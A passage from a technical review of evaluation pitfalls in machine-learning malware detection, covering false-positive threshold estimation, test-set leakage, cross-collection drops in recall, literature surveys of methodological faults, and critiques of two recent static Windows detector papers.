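The researchers could have made a fairer comparison even with so few apps. They could have fixed the model settings in advance, or chosen them by cross-validation within the 60 training apps of each batch, and then compared the drift detectors at equal numbers of retrainings.

### How many false positives a threshold rests on

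Researchers also choose the decision threshold from data, and a low target false positive rate leaves them very little data to choose it from. To get a rate of 0.1% on 10,000 benign validation files, they set the threshold so that it flags ten of them, which means those ten files alone determine it.

A count of ten false positives has a 95% interval of about 4.8 to 18.4, by the usual formula for rare events. The true false positive rate could therefore be roughly 0.05% to 0.18%. On a network that scans a million benign files a day, that would mean roughly 500 to 1,800 false alarms daily.

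| Benign validation files | Files flagged at 0.1% | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.18% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.094% to 0.106% |

For a single detector, this error can make recall look too high or too low. It becomes an upward bias when the researcher tries many settings and keeps the one with the highest recall at a 0.1% false positive rate. A setting that happens to give low scores to the most suspicious benign files in the validation set gets a lower threshold, which raises its recall and makes the researcher more likely to keep it.

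Many researchers skip the validation set and read the threshold from the ROC curve of the test set. They find the point on the curve where the false positive rate is 0.1% and report the recall there. The detector then meets its target exactly, but only because the researcher already knew how the test files would score. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, wrote that every earlier malware study they knew of had either done this or not explained its method. (Yang and colleagues, whose BODMAS paper appeared the same year, did set their threshold on validation files.)

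Nguyen and colleagues compared the two methods on EMBER 2018 and SOREL-20M. For some models, recall at a given false positive rate showed a relative difference of more than 30%, and the difference generally grew as the false positive rate fell. They measured the size of the difference but not its direction, so a threshold taken from the test curve may make a detector look better or worse than it is. The difference was smallest for a neural network on SOREL-20M, which has 2.5 million validation files. When they used only a fraction of that validation set, the differences grew and the lowest false positive rates became impossible to estimate.

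They object only to reading a single point off a test-set ROC curve and presenting it as the detector's performance in use. A researcher who wants to know how well a detector ranks files overall can use the whole curve, because that requires no threshold.

### Thresholds on newer files

The next table gives the actual false positive rates that Nguyen and colleagues got on test files after setting thresholds on validation files, with recall in brackets. Each detector averages several copies of one model, trained from different random starting points.

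| Detector | Target 1% | Target 0.1% | Target 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, EMBER 2018 | 1.81% (88.1%) | 0.155% (69.5%) | 0.008% (48.9%) |
| Boosted trees, SOREL-20M | 1.18% (80.6%) | 0.149% (52.6%) | 0.004% (23.0%) |
| Neural network, SOREL-20M | 0.87% (97.8%) | 0.097% (94.4%) | 0.009% (90.2%) |

The researchers had aimed for nine tenths of each target as a safety margin. The trees on EMBER should therefore have flagged 0.9% of benign files in the first column, but they flagged twice as many. A shortage of validation files can't explain the difference. EMBER has no validation set, so the researchers made one by five-fold cross-validation on the training files, 300,000 of which are benign. At a rate of 0.9%, 2,700 of those would be flagged, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 4% of its value.

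The more likely cause is that EMBER's test files are all newer than its training files, so cross-validation within the training period couldn't show how newer benign programs would score. Keeping the test files separate revealed the excess but didn't prevent it. Setting the threshold on the last month of the training period might have reduced it.

A detector that overshoots its target gains recall unfairly, so Nguyen and colleagues proposed a score that includes a penalty:

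score = recall − (actual rate − target rate) / target rate

The penalty applies only if the actual rate is above the target. At a target of 1%, the EMBER trees score 0.881 − 0.805, or about 0.08. The penalty is severe for low targets. A detector with 90% recall and an actual rate of 0.11% scores 0.8 at a target of 0.1%, but −9.1 at a target of 0.01%.

Another method uses the disagreement among copies of a model to get closer to the target. If the copies give a file very different scores, the training data probably contained few similar files. The method adds a correction to each file's average score, based on this disagreement and on how uncertain each copy is on its own, and learns the size of the correction from the validation files. For the EMBER trees, the simplest version of the correction cut the actual false positive rate from 1.81% to 1.49% and lowered recall from 88.1% to 86.8%.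 The detector still flagged about 50% more benign files than its target allowed.

Nguyen and colleagues' rule of thumb is to distrust a result if the size of the test set times the target rate is below 100, but their own lowest targets fail this test. On EMBER's 100,000 benign test files, the 0.008% in the table is eight files. Their main result, a recall of 80% on SOREL-20M with a target of 0.001%, is based on 12 false positives among 2.8 million benign files. The 95% interval for that count reaches about 21, or 0.0007%, so the network probably stayed within its limit, although the exact rate is uncertain.

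### One detector on five collections

Vieira and colleagues, whose detector lost most of its recall on an unfamiliar collection, chose their settings on a pool of files from EMBER 2018 and BODMAS and tested the result on four other collections. Their results can therefore be used to compare the effect of lucky choices of settings with the effect of a change of source. They reduced the 2,381 EMBER features to 128, 256 or 384, either by merging features with principal component analysis or by keeping those most useful to a tree model.

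They tried four kinds of tree-based model for each of the six reduced sets. They divided the pooled training and validation files into halves, trained and tuned one model on each half, and averaged the two models' scores with weights w and 1 − w. They tried values of w in steps of 0.1 and kept the one that did best on validation files. In total, they tried 11 weights for each of 24 pairs of models, in addition to the automatic search for hyperparameters.

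The best pair, boosted trees with 384 selected features, reached an F1 of 98.27% on the pool's test files. With 256 features, F1 was 98.26% and recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% was slightly higher (91.43% against 91.25%), so the choice between the two was nearly arbitrary. But luck in the selection can't have raised the score much, because picking the best of 24 equally good pairs on 50,000 test files would raise a measured accuracy of 98% by only about 0.1 points.

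The differences between collections were far larger. The table follows the pair with 384 features.

| Test files | F1 | Area under ROC curve | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER and BODMAS | 98.27% | 99.84% | 97.50% | 91.25% |
| TRITIUM | 98.22% | 99.79% | 96.28% | 81.10% |
| INFERNO | 92.30% | 97.72% | 86.47% | 81.91% |
| SOREL-20M | 83.50% | 94.92% | 35.46% | 14.78% |
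| ERMDS | 83.73% | 55.03% | 9.36% | 2.97% |

TRITIUM contains ordinary malware from 2022. INFERNO contains custom malware of the kind security testers write to imitate attackers. ERMDS contains files from 2022 collected to test detectors against obfuscation, such as packing and rewritten code.

Age doesn't explain this pattern. TRITIUM is newer than all the training files, and the detector did almost as well on it as on its own pool. SOREL-20M dates from 2017 to 2019, which overlaps with the training period, yet the detector did far worse on it. Where the files came from and how their collectors selected them probably matter more here.

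Some of the results at a false positive rate of 0.1% depend on very few files. INFERNO has 1,432 benign programs, so that rate allows one false positive there and fewer than 20 on TRITIUM. The pair's recall of 81.91% on INFERNO could change a lot if one benign program scored differently.

Vieira and colleagues also report the pair that did best on each outside collection. On SOREL-20M, the best pair used a different kind of tree model and had a recall of 54.64% at 1% false positives. They could identify it only from the SOREL-20M results, so they were choosing on test files. A company that had only EMBER and BODMAS would have installed the pair with a recall of 35.46% on SOREL-20M.

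The F1 scores raise a similar question, because F1 depends on a threshold. Vieira and colleagues call their score "best_f1" and don't state which files they used to set the threshold. The ERMDS result suggests that they set it on each test collection. The detector's area of 55.03% on ERMDS means that it ranked those files little better than chance, yet its F1 was 83.73%, higher than on SOREL-20M.

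The share of malware in ERMDS resolves the contradiction. The paper lists 30,229 malicious and 76,662 benign files, but these counts are probably swapped. If only 28% of the files were malicious, the published F1 of 83.73% would require an area under the ROC curve of at least 72%. If 72% were malicious, flagging every file would give almost the same F1, 83.5%. A threshold chosen to maximise F1 on ERMDS would flag nearly everything, because the detector couldn't separate malicious files from benign ones. A threshold carried over from EMBER and BODMAS would do so only by coincidence.

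If that is right, the F1 scores on outside collections are the best any threshold could have achieved, and a fixed threshold would have done worse. The recall figures may be flawed in the same way. If the researchers read the 1% point from SOREL-20M's own curve, 35.46% is the recall available to a user who could reset the threshold for SOREL-20M's benign files. With the old threshold, both recall and the false positive rate could be quite different.

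In a second experiment, Vieira and colleagues added ERMDS to the training pool. On the enlarged pool's own test files, the best pair's F1 was 98.12%, only 0.15 points different from before. On SOREL-20M, however, the area under the ROC curve for boosted trees with 384 features fell from 94.92% to 65.42%, and recall at 1% false positives fell from 35.46% to 6.04%. A researcher who compared the two training pools only by F1 on their own test files would have missed this drop.

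Validating on files from another source could have revealed the problem. A researcher with four collections from different sources can train on two, choose the settings and threshold on the third, and test once on the fourth. This favours settings that work on files from an unfamiliar source, and the final score comes from a source that wasn't used for training or tuning.

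## How common are these faults in published studies?

Several groups have reviewed published papers and counted the faults in them. Arp, Quiring and colleagues reviewed 30 papers published over ten years at four leading security conferences: ACM CCS, IEEE S&P, USENIX Security and NDSS. They picked the papers to represent machine learning in security. Only six are about malware detection, and the other 24 cover topics such as network intrusion, software vulnerabilities and ad blocking. The six include the original papers on Drebin and MaMaDroid and the first version of *TESSERACT*, so some of the reviewers were assessing their own papers.

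Two reviewers independently checked each paper for ten faults, then discussed it with a third who could settle disputes. They recorded each fault as present, partly present, absent or unclear from the text. When they couldn't agree whether a fault was present or partly present, they chose the milder rating. They revised their definitions twice and rated the papers again each time. Before they settled disputes, their agreement was 0.832 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Values above 0.8 count as reliable.

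Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of the papers and data snooping in 73%. Every paper had at least three of the ten faults, and the papers discussed only 22% of the instances in their text. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024), a shorter version of the review, gives the share of papers in which each fault was fully present. The table shows the six faults most relevant to malware detectors' scores.

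| Fault | Meaning | Fully present |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent what the detector will meet | 60% |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that would not be available in practice | 57% |
| Unsuitable measures | The scores ignore needs such as a low false positive rate | 33% |
| Spurious correlations | The model relies on features unrelated to the task | 20% |
| Biased parameter selection | Settings or thresholds depend on the test set | 10% |
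| Base-rate fallacy | The authors ignore class sizes when interpreting scores | 10% |

The two most common faults, sampling bias and data snooping, have broad definitions. Almost any malware collection differs somewhat from the files on users' computers, so the 90% figure for sampling bias is little guide to how wrong the scores were. Data snooping includes randomly splitting data that changes over time, computing word weights on all files, and discarding files because too few antivirus products flagged them. By that definition, EMBER and *TESSERACT* both committed data snooping when they left out files with ambiguous verdicts.

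Biased parameter selection looks rare, at three papers in 30, but the true number could be higher because the reviewers often couldn't judge it when the text didn't describe the hyperparameters or how they were tuned. The sample is also so small that, even if it had been random, three in 30 would be compatible with a rate anywhere from 2% to 27%.

### What the papers' authors said

Arp, Quiring and colleagues also surveyed 135 authors whose papers they had reviewed, and got 49 replies covering 13 of the 30 papers. All who replied agreed that their own paper might have at least one of the faults, and they named 2.77 on average. Of those who replied, 44% neither agreed nor disagreed that data snooping is easy to avoid.

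By contrast, 62% thought that biased parameter selection is easy to avoid. The percentage is probably of papers rather than people, since 8 of 13 is 62% and no whole number out of 49 rounds to it. Most of those asked did not reply, and authors interested in these faults may have been more likely to answer.

The review and survey show that these faults are common even in papers accepted by selective conferences, and that many authors acknowledge them. Six papers are too few to give a rate for malware detectors. The review and survey also don't show how much each score was inflated. The team measured inflation in only four fields, including Android malware, where it used the experiment on app markets.

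### How researchers choose benign files

In *Challenges and Pitfalls in Malware Research*, Botacin, Ceschin and colleagues reviewed 491 of the most cited malware papers from leading security conferences between 2000 and 2018. Of these, 132 proposed a defence. Only 15 papers on defences explained whether and how the researchers had checked that their benign files were harmless, and only seven discussed whether their mix of files suited the place where the detector would be used.

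Failing to check benign files can lower a detector's score as well as raise it. If 1% of the files labelled benign are malicious, a perfect detector will appear to have a false positive rate of 1%. But if the same unwanted program is labelled benign in both the training and test sets, a detector can learn to classify it as benign, which will be scored as correct.

Botacin and colleagues also describe an easily missed fault, which arises when the benign files are installers. Download sites usually offer installers, which pack a program's components into one compressed file. Static features taken from an installer can miss the strings and imported functions of the program inside. If the malware in a collection consists of unpacked programs and the benign files are installers, a detector may learn to tell installers from other files. None of the papers that collected benign software from download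 sites said whether the researchers had tested the installers or the installed programs, though some may have installed the programs first without mentioning it.

### Forty-two Android datasets

Chow and colleagues surveyed datasets instead of individual experiments. In July 2025 they collected papers from the same four conferences that cited Drebin or Malgenome, an older collection of Android malware. They added the top 100 Google Scholar results for "Android malware detection", then searched for papers that cited each new dataset they found. In total, they went through 527 papers and found 42 datasets.

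The study checked each of 42 datasets against its own five recommendations, which cover dates, temporal splits, app markets, labelling thresholds and size. Forty datasets violated at least three of them. Only seven had been tested on several temporal splits, and more than half combined apps from different sources. Seventeen were large enough to represent the apps they were drawn from, but none of their creators explained how they chose the size.

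Violating a recommendation doesn't always distort a score. A dataset violates the labelling recommendation if it requires four antivirus detections, rather than two, to label an app as malware. When Chow and colleagues resampled Transcendent with a threshold of two, the HCC detector's average yearly score fell only from 0.46 to 0.45. The same change to APIGraph, which had required 15 detections, lowered HCC's score over the whole test period from 0.84 to 0.77.

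The app counts that Chow and colleagues list give a malware share for 40 of the datasets.

| Malware share | Number of datasets |
|---|---|
| 15% or less | 11 |
| 20% to 35% | 5 |
| 45% to 60% | 15 |
| More than 60% | 3 |
| Malware only | 6 |

The largest group is roughly balanced. Anyone who uses one of the six malware-only datasets has to find benign apps elsewhere, so the two classes are likely to differ in source or age.

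Six datasets have a malware share within half a percentage point of 10%, the figure that *TESSERACT* proposed in 2019. All six appeared at the four leading conferences in 2019 or later, and one of them is *TESSERACT*'s own. Ten datasets with both malware and benign samples appeared elsewhere in those years, and nine of them were between 45% and 54% malware. The advice on realistic shares therefore seems to have had little influence outside the leading conferences. Its spread was limited even there, because four of the six datasets have authors in common.

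These shares are for whole datasets. A researcher can still draw a test set with a different mix, so a balanced dataset doesn't prove that a published precision figure came from a balanced test set.

Many of the datasets are also old. Only three contain apps from after 2020, and about a quarter have no stated dates. At least 14 reuse apps from Malgenome or Drebin, whose malware dates from 2010 to 2012, and one of those 14 was published in 2023. But the survey may overstate this reuse because it began with papers that cited Malgenome and Drebin.

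### Why repeating a study may not reveal its faults

Readers could settle many of these doubts if researchers published their code and lists of files. *Unraveling the Key of Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024) found that nearly half of the detectors it examined had no public code or data. The detectors also used different tools to take apps apart, which can extract different features from the same app. A team that has to guess the original tool and settings may get a different score even if the original experiment was sound. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* lists this lack of reproducibility among the field's main problems.

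But reproducing a score doesn't show that the test was fair. *TESSERACT* came close to MaMaDroid's published F1 when 90% of its own apps were malicious, but it had to test a lower share as well to find that the score depended on the mix. A useful reproduction therefore repeats the original test and then changes one choice at a time.

### Two recent papers in detail

Two recent papers on static Windows detectors illustrate these choices. Both appeared in the same journal, so they can't show how common the choices are across the field.

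*Shared API Call Insights for Optimized Malware Detection in Portable Executable Files* (Kmiti, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 classifiers that detect malware from the Windows functions a program calls. Removing duplicates and balancing the classes reduced its dataset from 674 malicious and 644 benign files to 357 of each. *Large-Scale Static Malware Detection Using Classical Machine Learning Models* (Fauzan, Pinandita and Utomo, 2026) compared four classifiers on the labelled training files of EMBER 2018.

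| | Kmiti and colleagues | Fauzan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Files used | 714 | 600,000 |
| Malware share | 50% | 50% |
| Malware source | VirusShare, 2012 to 2024 | EMBER 2018; original source not stated |
| Benign source | System32 folder of Windows 10 | EMBER 2018; original source not stated |
| Split | Random, 70% training and 30% test | Random, 80% training and 20% test, repeated five times |
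| Files used to choose features | All files, before the split | None; all 2,381 features kept |
| Files used to compute rescaling | None; features not rescaled | Not stated |
| Files used to choose settings | Defaults or a small search; cross-validation on training files | Defaults for three models; cross-validation for XGBoost, files not stated |
| Decision threshold | 0.5, fixed in advance | Not stated |
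| Best accuracy | 98.14% | 96.74% |

### The study of 714 files

The main weakness in the study by Kmiti and colleagues is that all the benign files came from Windows itself. Raff and colleagues found that a detector trained this way can simply learn to recognise Windows files. Kmiti and colleagues didn't test on programs from other publishers, so it's unclear whether their detector has the same problem. They acknowledge that their small, balanced dataset limits how far the result applies.

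They also chose their features before the split, keeping the 558 functions that appeared in at least one malicious and one benign file. Test labels therefore influenced the list, but this leak may have lowered the score. Suppose a function appears in ten malicious training files, no benign training files and one benign test file. The test file puts the function on the list. The model then learns from the training files that the function indicates malware, which makes it more likely to misclassify the test file. The rule also discards every function that only malware uses, although these might be the most useful for detection.

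The published accuracies correspond to whole numbers of errors on 215 test files. The best model, a set of randomised decision trees called Extra Trees, made four errors and three other models made five each, so a single file separated first place from second. The 95% interval for the accuracy of Extra Trees runs from about 95% to 99.5%, without adjusting for its selection as the best of 13 models.

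Its false positive rate is also about 1%, roughly twice the published 0.46%. The published figure matches one false alarm divided by all 215 test files instead of by the roughly 100 benign ones. With one false alarm among so few files, the true rate could be as high as about 5%.

### The EMBER study

Fauzan and colleagues acknowledge that their random split ignores time and can put related malware in both the training and test sets. They could have avoided the first problem by testing on EMBER 2018's own, newer test files, which they didn't use.

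The random split may also have affected the study's main finding, that a random forest was more accurate than XGBoost (96.74% against 94.93%). The forest's trees had no depth limit, while XGBoost's were limited to eight levels, and a random split can favour deeper trees. The forest might still win on newer files, but this experiment can't show that. Accuracy varied little between the five random splits, with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points for the forest, so the result is stable for files from this period but may not hold for later ones.

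Tuning is less of a concern here. Fauzan and colleagues chose XGBoost's settings by cross-validation and used them for all five splits. Even if the search used only one split's training files, it would have included about 80% of the test files in each of the other splits. But any advantage would have gone to XGBoost, which lost, and would probably have been tiny with 120,000 test files per split. The missing detail about rescaling also matters little for this comparison, since rescaling hardly affects tree-based models.

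The paper also gives conflicting figures for the forest's errors. Its results table shows a precision of 97.7% and a recall of 95.7%. Its confusion matrix shows 58,700 malicious files caught, 1,300 missed and 2,530 false alarms, which works out to a precision of 95.9% and a recall of 97.8%. The two classes may have been swapped in either the table or the matrix. The false positive rate is about 2.3% according to the table and 4.2% according to the matrix. If 1% of files were malicious, about 30% of alarms would be for files that really were malicious using the table's figures, and 19% using the matrix's.
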